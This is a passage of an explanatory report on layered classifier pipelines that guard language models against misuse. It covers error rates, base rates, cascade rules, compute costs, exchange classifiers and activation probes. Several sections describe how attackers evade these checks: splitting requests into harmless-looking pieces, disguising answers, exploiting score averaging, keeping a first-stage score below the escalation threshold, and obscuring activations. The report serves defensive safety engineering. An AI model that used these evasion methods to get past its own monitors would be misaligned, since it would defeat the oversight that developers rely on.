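# Staged detection pipelines: how detectors are combined and how the combination holds up against attackers who know it

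## Detectors, thresholds and errors

A staged detection pipeline is a series of detectors placed around a system to stop harmful or tampered inputs from producing a result. Each stage consists of a detector, the material it reads and what happens when it flags something. Developers of large language models (programs that write text in reply to a prompt) use these pipelines to guard against misuse. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI use them around Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Safety engineers call this idea defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model, in which every slice has holes but something gets through the stack only where the holes line up.

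### Scores and thresholds

A detector is a program that scores an input for harmfulness or tampering and flags it when the score passes a threshold. McKenzie and colleagues write this as a function f that maps text to a number between 0 and 1, plus a threshold t in the same range. Training determines f. The threshold is set separately, so an operator can change it without retraining.

A detector's miss rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Computer security uses different terms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls the false positive rate the false alarm rate and uses the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate.

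Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more of everything, so the miss rate falls and the false positive rate rises. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, with one point for each possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Flagging at random gives the straight diagonal between them, and a useful detector's curve bows above it. Axelsson points out that the curve should have no dips, because an operator could choose at random between the thresholds on either side of a dip and do better. Changing the threshold only moves the operator along the curve, so getting a better curve requires a better detector.

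A low miss rate means little without the false positive rate that accompanies it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype that Anthropic built mainly to resist attack. It held up well but would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Their later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. They set its thresholds by searching for the combination that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits.

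Researchers who compare detectors usually similarly fix the false positive rate and report the miss rate, but the rate they fix varies widely. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to Anthropic's earlier system, set most of their detectors to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. McKenzie and colleagues accepted a false positive rate of 15% on harmless queries, which they consider impractically high for most uses. Miss rates measured at such different settings cannot be compared directly.

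### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector has a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 10,089 flags are right, or about 0.9%. In general, if b is the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful), m the miss rate and a the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

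share of flags that are right = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)a]

Because b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. A detector that missed nothing would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would raise it to about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to drop to 0.009%, or one harmless request in about 11,000.

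The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to judge a test by its accuracy and overlook how common the thing it detects is. Axelsson applied it to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten entries. In the later journal version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he calculates that with perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless entries, about 66% of alarms are genuine. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but with perfect detection and one false alarm per thousand harmless entries, it falls to around 2%. Studies of plant operators suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm well before its reliability falls that low.

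The effect also surprised practitioners in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), whose detector of malicious computer commands produced far more false positives than they had expected. They accepted these and had human analysts sift the alerts, because a detector tuned to raise fewer alerts would have missed more real attacks. A chatbot that has to answer within seconds can't wait for an analyst, so a false positive may mean refusing an ordinary question. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that some filters do this often enough to frustrate users.

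This is one reason for adding stages. A second detector could re-examine the 10,089 flagged requests and clear most of the harmless ones. It could be slow and thorough because it would not process the other 989,911.

The other reason is to save compute. In Sharma and colleagues' later system, running two classifiers over all traffic added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues instead check all traffic with a detector that uses very little compute, then check whatever it marks as suspicious with one that uses more. In a month-long trial on live traffic from December 2025, the first detector passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. They report that the system uses roughly a fortieth of the compute of their earlier design, which ran one large classifier on every exchange, though part of the saving came from newer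 models and better engineering.

At those rates, about 55,000 of every million requests would get a second check and 500 would be refused. If one request in ten thousand were harmful, as in the example above, at least 400 of the 500 refused requests would still be harmless.

### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

Research on attacks against detectors comes mostly from two settings, and image classification is the older one. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could change a picture that a neural network classified correctly, by an amount hardly visible to a person, and make the network give almost any answer they liked. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition, in which x′ is an adversarial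 example for an input x with true label y if x′ is close to x and the classifier gets x′ wrong. In the best-known case, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a network gives "panda" a probability of 57.7% for the original photograph and "gibbon" 99.3% for the altered one.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why small changes to an input can mislead a classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by a small amount ε, always in the direction that raises the total, changes the sum by εmn, where m here is the average size of a weight. No pixel value changes by more than ε, but an image has many thousands of them, so the sum can change a lot. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing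 to happen. Researchers are still studying how widespread this weakness is, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

A detector is often a second network trained to tell ordinary images from tampered ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an early detector that was trained on alterations of one size and failed on smaller ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examines ten detection methods and reports attacks that defeated them all. Checking an image with another network may not help either, because Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair share of the images made to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on different data.

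Language models are a newer setting. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt, or a way of writing prompts, that gets the harmful answer anyway. A universal jailbreak is one prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on these because a novice attempting something like a chemical weapon would need detailed, reliable answers at many successive steps, and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. In their simple model of such an attempt, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same strategy works on most of the questions.

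*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaks and adversarial examples as the same kind of problem. The logic of combining detectors applies to both, but specific numbers carry over less well. An image attacker has to keep the change to the image small, while someone writing a prompt can write anything. Automatic search that uses little compute beats people at fooling image classifiers, but Nasr and colleagues note that skilled people still routinely outdo automatic methods against language models.

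Studies in both settings report an attack success rate. For language models, this is the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains a harmful result within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts strongly affects the rate. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) put 100 undisguised harmful requests to several models. Vicuna, an older open model, complied at least once with 58 of the requests within five attempts each, 83 within fifteen and 98 within eighty. Claude Sonnet 4 complied at least once with 5 within five attempts and 9 within eighty.

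Most studies use another language model to judge which answers are harmful, and these judges make mistakes, both missing harmful answers and flagging harmless ones. The standard for harm also varies between studies. Sharma and colleagues paid their testers for any answer with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, while McKenzie and colleagues counted only answers that their judge gave the highest harmfulness rating.

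### One request through a simple pipeline

The detectors around a language model are often guard models, which are language models trained or instructed to classify text. Luo and Han list WildGuard and LlamaGuard among the public ones. The simplest pipeline places the guarded model between two detectors.

The prompt check scores a user's prompt q, and the user gets a refusal if the score reaches the threshold. Otherwise the prompt goes to the guarded model M, which may well refuse because of its training. If M answers, the response check scores the answer M(q). In the notation of McKenzie and colleagues, the user receives M(q) only if f_q(q) < t_q and f_r(M(q)) < t_r, where f_q and t_q are the prompt check's scoring function and threshold, and f_r and t_r are the response check's. Other pipelines send doubtful cases to a second detector or average the detectors' scores.

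Most chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a response check that waited for the end would come too late to stop the user from reading it. Sharma and colleagues' check rescores the text after every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off as soon as the score crosses the threshold. The code that acts on the detectors' scores needs testing as much as the detectors do. During their trials, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the response check had flagged the answer, and one participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the error.

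An attacker facing this arrangement needs a prompt that looks harmless, a model that complies and an answer that looks harmless. Sharma and colleagues measured what each part contributed by rerunning a random tenth of the prompts their testers had written. With only the model's safety training as protection, about 14% of attacks succeeded. That figure is low partly because many testers had softened their questions until little harm was left in them. Adding the prompt check cut the success rate to 2%, about a seventh of the original, and adding the response check cut it to 0.5%, about a quarter of what remained.

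These figures come from rerunning stored prompts, and no attacker had the chance to see what failed and try something else, so they are not fixed properties of the detectors. Researchers distinguish static attacks, which are made without regard to the defence being tested (a published list of old jailbreaks, for example), from adaptive attacks, which an attacker who knows the defence designs against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that an adaptive attack must come after the defence is complete, and that any change to the defence calls for a new attack.

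Attackers who adapt to a defence can succeed far more often than in its published evaluation. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences for language models, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Defenders' own adaptive tests can also miss stronger attacks. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences for image classifiers, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and found stronger attacks on every one.

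Most of those defences were used alone, and a pipeline should do better than any of its stages. The rest of this report covers how much better it does, what the combination misses when each stage misses some attacks, and whether that changes when the attacker knows the stages.

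## Rules for joining detectors: blocking, escalation and score averaging

How much a second detector adds depends on what the pipeline does when the two detectors disagree. Under a blocking rule, a flag from any stage stops the request. The prompt check and response check described above work this way. Under an escalation rule, a flag from the first stage only sends the request to a second stage, which decides. Score averaging takes a weighted mean of the detectors' scores and applies a single threshold to it.

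### Blocking and escalation

Call the two detectors' miss rates m₁ and m₂ and their false positive rates a₁ and a₂. Suppose for now that they err independently, so that one detector's mistake on a request makes the other's neither more nor less likely. Under blocking, a harmful request gets through only if both detectors miss it, and a harmless one gets through only if neither flags it:

blocking: miss rate = m₁m₂; false positive rate = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂

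Under escalation the pipeline stops a request only if both detectors flag it, so the formulas change places:

escalation: miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) = m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂; false positive rate = a₁a₂

In this example, two detectors check the same million requests, 100 of which are harmful. Each has a 10% miss rate and a 1% false positive rate, as in the earlier example.

| | Miss rate | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
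|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Blocking | 1% | 1.99% | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Escalation | 19% | 0.01% | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Escalation nearly eliminates the false alarms, but it misses more harmful requests than a single detector would. The first stage lets 10 of the 100 through, so the second never receives them, and the second lets through 9 of the remaining 90. An attacker needs to evade only one of the two stages, so even a very good second stage doesn't stop someone who can reliably get past the first. Under blocking, the same request has to evade every stage.

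Part of this holds even when the detectors' errors are related. Blocking flags whatever either detector flags, so its miss rate can't be higher than either detector's, and its false positive rate can't be lower. Escalation flags only what both detectors flag, so its miss rate can't be lower than either detector's, and its false positive rate can't be higher.

An operator can reduce the number of harmful requests that escalation misses by lowering the first stage's threshold. A flag there triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so the first stage can tolerate many more false positives. If it missed 1% of harmful requests and flagged 10% of harmless ones, the pipeline would miss 10.9% of harmful requests, barely more than the second stage would miss alone, and would refuse 0.1% of harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues took this approach with their first two-stage system, setting the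 first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test sets. That protects against attacks resembling the ones they had collected, but a new kind of attack that scores low at the first stage still never reaches the second.

### The face detector

Engineers call a chain of stages like this a cascade. The best-known early example is the face detector that Viola and Jones (2001) described in *Robust Real-time Object Detection*. It scanned every part of a photograph at many sizes, checking tens of thousands of small windows, almost none of which contained a face. Each stage either rejected a window permanently or passed it to the next stage, and a window counted as a face only if it passed every stage. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade had already used a fast neural network to pick out regions for a slower, more accurate one. Viola and Jones extended the idea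 to 32 stages.

Their first stage compared the brightness of a few rectangular areas, such as the eyes and the cheeks, and took about 60 processor instructions. On their validation images, it kept every face and rejected 60% of non-faces. *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* explains that it may be impossible to build a simple classifier that makes few errors overall, yet possible to build one that almost never misses a face.

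For a cascade of K stages, they give the overall detection rate D and false positive rate F as

D = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K and F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

where dᵢ and fᵢ are the rates of stage i on the windows that reach it. Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and wrongly pass 30% of non-faces give D = 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and F = 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. A stage that passes nearly a third of the non-faces is a poor classifier by itself, but ten of them in a row make an excellent one.

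These formulas don't assume independence, because they use each stage's error rates on the inputs that earlier stages passed. Testing each stage separately on ordinary images therefore won't give the cascade's error rates. Viola and Jones note that the non-faces that survive the early stages are harder than typical ones, so later stages make more false positives on them at any given detection rate. The 0.01% false positive rate for escalation in the table above is probably too low for the same reason. It assumes that the second detector flags 1% of the harmless requests it receives, but the first detector has already flagged all of these. If the second detector flagged 20% of them, the pipeline's false positive rate would be 0.2%, twenty times the figure in the table.

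Viola and Jones trained each later stage on non-faces that the earlier stages had wrongly passed. In the journal version, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), they add that they could in effect search hundreds of millions of non-faces for 10,000 hard ones to train the last stages, far more than they could have used to train a single large classifier.

They also compared a cascade of ten small classifiers with one large classifier that used as many image features as the ten together. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster. In a later 38-stage version, the average window went through fewer than two stages.

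The faces came from ordinary photographs that nobody had altered to get past the first stage, so a detection rate of 99% on them is a reasonable guide to the rate on new photographs. The same rate would be a less reliable guide for a chatbot, because attackers search for the 1% of inputs that the detector misses.

### Averaging scores

The weighted mean of two scores z₁ and z₂ is

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

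where α is a weight between 0 and 1, and the pipeline flags the request if z reaches the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues average logits instead of probabilities. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at 50%, about 3.9 at 98% and about −3.9 at 2%, and it has no upper or lower limit.

If both detectors use the same threshold, blocking flags a request when the higher score reaches it, and escalation flags a request when the lower score does. A weighted mean lies between the two scores, so averaging at that threshold flags everything that escalation flags and nothing that blocking lets through. In the running example, its miss rate would be between 1% and 19%. The exact rate depends on how the detectors' scores are distributed, not just on their individual miss rates.

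Averaging can do better than both blocking and escalation if the operator chooses a new threshold for the mean. Suppose each detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless requests and one for harmful ones, far enough apart to give the 1% false positive rate and 10% miss rate. Averaging two independent scores leaves the centres of the curves in place and narrows each curve by a factor of √2, so they overlap less. At blocking's false positive rate of 1.99%, the average would miss about 0.1% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for blocking. At escalation's 0.01%, it would miss about 8%, compared with 19% for escalation. Averaging does better because it uses how high each score was, while blocking and escalation use only whether each score passed the threshold. But both detectors have to run on every request, so averaging saves no compute.

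An attacker can exploit score averaging to pass a request that blocking would have stopped. With equal weights and a threshold of zero, a request that one detector gives a 98% probability of harm will still pass if the attacker can get the other detector's probability below 2%.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

There is a best rule for combining detectors, provided the operator knows how they behave on harmful and harmless requests and that behaviour stays the same. Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, work it out for detectors that only flag or don't flag. Two such detectors can produce four patterns: both flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, or neither does. The likelihood ratio of a pattern is

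ℓ(pattern) = P(pattern | harmful) / P(pattern | harmless)

The rule is to flag the patterns whose ratio exceeds some cutoff. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule catches more harmful requests at the same false positive rate. (To hit a particular false positive rate exactly, the operator may have to flag a pattern at the cutoff only some of the time, at random.)

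For the two independent detectors in the example, the ratios are

- both flag: (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.01) = 8,100
- exactly one particular detector flags: (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 9.1
- neither flags: (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.01

A cutoff between 9.1 and 8,100 flags a request only when both detectors do, which is escalation. A cutoff between 0.01 and 9.1 flags it when either does, which is blocking. Barreno and colleagues prove that both rules are among the best available whenever the detectors are independent and each is better than chance. The choice between them then depends on how many false positives the operator will accept for each additional harmful request caught. Going from escalation to blocking in the table catches 18 more harmful requests and flags 19,798 more harmless ones, or about 1,100 for each. An operator may accept that ratio when screening for chemical weapons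 but not for mild rudeness.

The same reasoning supports averaging. The likelihood ratio of two independent scores is the product of their individual ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If a detector's probabilities are well calibrated (of the requests it scores at 80%, about 80% are harmful), its logit is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio plus a constant. Adding the logits, or averaging them with equal weights, is then the best rule. Unequal weights can correct for an overconfident detector. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair of detectors by testing them on the same attacks they used to report results, which tends to inflate the results slightly. For their best pair, though, equal weights were close to the best choice.

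When detectors are not independent, the best rule can treat a flag from one of them as evidence against a positive. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, the second detector is slightly better than chance on its own, flagging 42.5% of positive cases and 40% of negative ones. But the likelihood ratio is 3.75 when only the first detector flags and 3.25 when both do. Once the first detector's answer is known, a flag from the second makes a positive less likely. Blocking and escalation are both suboptimal here. Two of the three useful rules count the second detector's flag against a positive, which a weighted vote with positive weights can't do.

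In practice the operator has to estimate the ratios by counting how often each pattern occurs in labelled data. Barreno and colleagues did this with five classifiers on four public datasets, and the combined rule beat each individual classifier on the test data. They were uncertain how well the rule would work when the estimates contained errors. The number of patterns doubles with each added detector, and the frequencies of rare patterns are hard to estimate. In the example above, only one harmless request in 10,000 is flagged by both detectors, so even a set of 100,000 harmless requests would contain only about ten such requests.

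A more serious problem for a pipeline under attack is that the proof assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, but attackers choose what they send. Once they find a kind of harmful request that produces a low-ratio pattern, they can send more of it. The ratios estimated from older attacks then become wrong, so the rule that was best for the earlier mixture of requests may not be best for the new one.

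### What a cascade costs

Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of running each stage on one request, and e the share of requests that the first stage escalates. The average cost per request is

c = c₁ + e·c₂

Each further stage adds its own cost times the share of requests that reach it. Because harmful requests are rare, e is close to the first stage's false positive rate. A cascade costs less than running the second stage on every request if e is below 1 − c₁/c₂.

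Cunningham and colleagues report enough about their first two-stage system to check the formula. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting c₂ to 1 gives a total of 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches their figure. By the same formula, running the second stage on all traffic would use 2.3 times as much compute. They measured a larger saving, a factor of 5.4, but in comparison with an older classifier that used more compute. They credit a factor of 3 to the updated second-stage classifier alone, which leaves 1.8 for the cascade. Rounding, or overheads left out of the formula, could explain why this is less than 2.3.

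The first stage used 77% of the compute, so escalating less traffic could save at most another 23%. Larger savings required a first stage that used less compute. The first detector in Anthropic's later system is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. With c₁ near zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the formula gives 0.055, about one-eighth of 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report a roughly eightfold reduction.

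That system also combines escalation with score averaging. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the second classifier's logit. An attacker who fools the second classifier may still fail, because the probe's logit counts towards the final score. However, the second classifier never runs if the attacker keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold.

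### When a cascade loses accuracy

Anthropic's first cascade seems to have achieved its savings with little loss of protection. Human testers found serious weaknesses in it at about the same rate as in the single classifier it replaced, though these rates are based on only five weaknesses in the cascade and two in the single classifier. But a cascade can do worse than its second stage alone, as one did in a test in *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026).

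CTO, a small language model for security work made by Alias Robotics, can answer a yes-or-no question in two ways. A fast first stage gives a probability without writing any text, and a slower judge writes out its answer. In the cascade, the judge handles only the cases where the first stage's probability is inconclusive. On a code-review task, the first stage took 111 milliseconds, the judge took 616, and 36% of cases went to the judge. The formula for average time is again close, predicting 333 milliseconds where Mayoral-Vilches measured 335.

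The harder test used 300 harmful and 210 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a public test set.

| | Harmful requests caught (of 300) | Harmless requests flagged (of 210) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 264 | 13 |
| Judge alone | 289 | 30 |
| Cascade | 279 | 32 |

The cascade caught ten fewer harmful requests than the judge alone and flagged two more harmless ones. The difference of two in 210 could easily be chance, but the cascade showed no sign of a gain in accuracy to offset the ten extra misses. Its benefit was fewer calls to the judge.

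When this cascade's first stage was confident, its verdict was final whether it had flagged or cleared the request, so the judge could not correct confident mistakes of either kind. This was not pure escalation, which with the same two detectors and thresholds would have flagged at most 13 harmless requests but caught at most 264 harmful ones. Blocking would have caught at least 289 harmful requests and flagged between 30 and 43 harmless ones, and it would have run the judge on every request the first stage had not stopped.

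A slower judge isn't always more accurate than the first stage. Mayoral-Vilches found that in detecting whether a model had refused a request, the first stage was right 96.5% of the time and the judge only 76.7%. The cascade, which passed the first stage's doubtful cases to the judge, was right 82.3% of the time. On the code-review task, the cascade did better than either alone, with 90.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on vulnerable and on safe code) against 84.1% for the first stage and 88.8% for the judge. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that combining the two helps when they are about equally accurate and make their mistakes on different cases.

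## What each stage sees: prompts, responses, whole exchanges and activations

Two detectors that read the same text often make the same mistakes, so developers also vary what each stage reads. A stage can read the user's prompt, the language model's response, or the whole exchange of prompt and response. It can also read the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute for each token.

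### What each view misses

A prompt check runs before the model writes anything, so when it catches a harmful request, the user sees no part of an answer and the operator doesn't pay to generate one. But the check can only predict the answer from the request. Some prompts aren't recognisably harmful until the model follows their instructions, and others look alarming even though the model would have refused them anyway.

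A response check reads what the user would receive, so innocent phrasing in the request doesn't help an attacker if the answer is plainly dangerous. But the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. "Yes, but use twice as much of the second one" could come from a recipe or from instructions for making a poison, and nothing in the response shows which.

An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the response together, which settles cases like that one. It also receives everything the attacker wrote, including any text meant to mislead a detector.

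An activation probe relies on the guarded model to interpret the text. To answer a disguised request, the model has to work out what the request means, which should leave traces in its activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so reading them takes very little extra compute. But a probe works only for the model it was built for. OpenAI trains and tunes a separate set of probes for each model because activation patterns differ, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model. Probes can also be evaded, and McKenzie and colleagues cite research in which attackers did so by obscuring a model's activations.

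A probe can run on the prompt alone or continue while the model writes. If it stops at the end of the prompt, it can't catch a response that turns harmful later, just like any other prompt check.

### From separate checks to an exchange classifier

Anthropic's January 2025 system was the simple pipeline described earlier, with one check on the prompt and another on the response. Cunningham and colleagues later tested their own version, which checked prompts with a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and responses with an even smaller internal model.

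Testers got past the prompt check by splitting harmful content into pieces that looked harmless on their own and having the model reassemble them. They got past the response check by having the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without the prompt.

These attacks also make the guarded model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the response, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. An attacker using either would get much less reliable help. The gap between the two worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find other versions that reduce accuracy less.

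They replaced both checks with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then rescores the exchange after each new batch of tokens the model writes. It stores its intermediate results for earlier text, so each batch adds little computation. They built it without special training by giving the existing prompt check the response as well. They expected this to help against split-up requests because the model's answer tends to bring the pieces back together, often in forms that the prompt check had learned to recognise.

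The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the two checks it replaced, because a Haiku-sized model now read every response. Per attempt, testers found serious weaknesses in it less than half as often as in the earlier system. Some of that improvement may have come from the larger model, since the experiment increased the size of the model reading the responses and added the prompt to its input at the same time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier tests showed that a system's resistance to attack depends mostly on its classifiers.

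### Should a response check read the prompt?

McKenzie and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation FAR.AI, did the opposite in their test pipeline and never gave the response check the prompt. Some of their guard models were designed to read both the prompt and the response, and for these they left the prompt blank.

Having the second check read only the response is meant to prevent a single piece of text from fooling both checks. Under a blocking rule, a second check is useful because the attacker has to defeat it separately. If it reads the prompt, misleading text that got past the prompt check may fool it too. If it reads only the response, the attacker can influence it only through what the guarded model writes, which is harder because the attacker has to get the model to produce text that misleads the check.

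Anthropic argues for including the prompt when checking responses, based on attacks that worked. Testers used the prompt to tell the model how to disguise its answers, and the response check couldn't see the prompt, so it lacked the key to the disguise. Because the prompt influences the response, an attacker can still affect what an isolated response check reads. A better classifier that saw only the response would have had the same problem whenever the response couldn't be interpreted on its own.

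Checking a response in isolation therefore helps against text crafted to fool a detector, while checking it in context helps against answers whose meaning is hidden. An operator could run both an exchange classifier and an isolated response check and block whatever either flags, but this would use more compute and produce the false positives of both. Cunningham and colleagues mention this combination but tested the exchange classifier alone.

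The two teams also disagree less than they seem to. McKenzie and colleagues expect that real pipelines may need a detector that reads both the prompt and the response to handle ambiguous cases. They chose a test setting that avoided such ambiguity, and one of their two sets of requests contains only questions whose answers would be unmistakably dangerous. A check that reads only the response should do well in that setting if the attacker doesn't disguise the answers. Neither team tested the same response check with and without the prompt, so their results don't show how much protection either choice adds by itself.

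### Anthropic's cheaper systems

Cunningham and colleagues accepted the extra computation needed to read whole exchanges, then looked for ways to read them less often. Both stages of the cascade described earlier were exchange classifiers, and the larger one was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5.

The production system of January 2026 used an activation probe as its first stage instead. The probe reads the activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, throughout every exchange. It escalates roughly 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the system averages the two scores.

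| System | What reads the traffic | Compute overhead relative to the first system | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | Prompt check and response check | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier on every exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | Activation probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

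The production system's overhead is 3.5% of the first system's overhead, so it is much less than 3.5% of the compute needed to run Claude. If the first system still added 23.7% to that compute, the production system would add about 0.8%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. But their own version of the original system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the new system refuses about a third less than that. It refuses slightly more than the two systems that came between, although Cunningham and colleagues may not have measured all these systems on the same traffic. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on the result.

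### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

The probe in the production system has to produce a score at every token, because users read the answer as it appears. Let ψₜ be the list of activations at token t, taken from every layer of the model. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

The result zₜ is a logit, so a positive value means the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 50%. Computing zₜ takes very little arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running Gemma 3 4B, a small model that could serve as a separate classifier, would take about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

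Individual tokens produce erratic scores, and one high score could cut off a harmless answer. During training the probe therefore uses the average over the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, with M = 16

If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 12, their average is about −1.1, so the isolated spike has no effect. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 3 average 3, which stands out clearly. In deployment, Cunningham and colleagues instead use an exponential moving average, which gives older tokens progressively less weight. This smooths the scores in much the same way, and the system has to store only one number between tokens.

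The training labels are a harder problem. Each training example is a whole exchange labelled harmful or harmless, but a harmful answer may open with several ordinary sentences, and a harmless exchange may open with the same ones. Standard training penalises the probe equally for errors at every token. Because those shared sentences are sometimes labelled harmful and sometimes harmless, training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on them, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet.

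Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe already scores as most harmful. The weight on token t is

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange. (These weights wₜ are separate from the w that multiplies the activations.) The total penalty is the sum of each token's usual penalty, the cross-entropy, multiplied by its weight. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores. With a very large τ, every token would count equally. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

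For example, suppose a harmful exchange has 100 scored tokens. The first 90 are an innocent opening with smoothed scores of −4, and the last 10 are harmful and score 3. With equal weights, the opening would account for almost the whole penalty, and training would push its scores up. With the weights above, the 90 opening tokens together get only 0.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, provided it gives the harmful tokens high scores.

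In a harmless exchange, the same weighting increases the penalty for false alarms. If 99 tokens score −4 and one scores 3, that token gets about 92% of the weight, and the total penalty is nearly 60 times what it would be with equal weights. This suits a streaming detector, where one confident mistake cuts off everything after it. Weighting tokens by the probe's confidence in either direction wouldn't work, because it would penalise confident, correct "harmless" scores at the start of a harmful exchange.

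Smoothing and weighting each reduced the attack success rate in tests, and using both reduced it further. Reading more layers also helped. The probe that read every layer let through about 1.4% of attacks at the usual 0.1% refusal setting, which was better than the smaller of the two classifiers in the earlier cascade and almost as good as the larger. However, these were stored attacks from earlier testers, none of whom had been trying to get past a probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers, which is a good reason to give it a second stage instead of letting it refuse requests by itself.

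### Finding a short request in a long prompt

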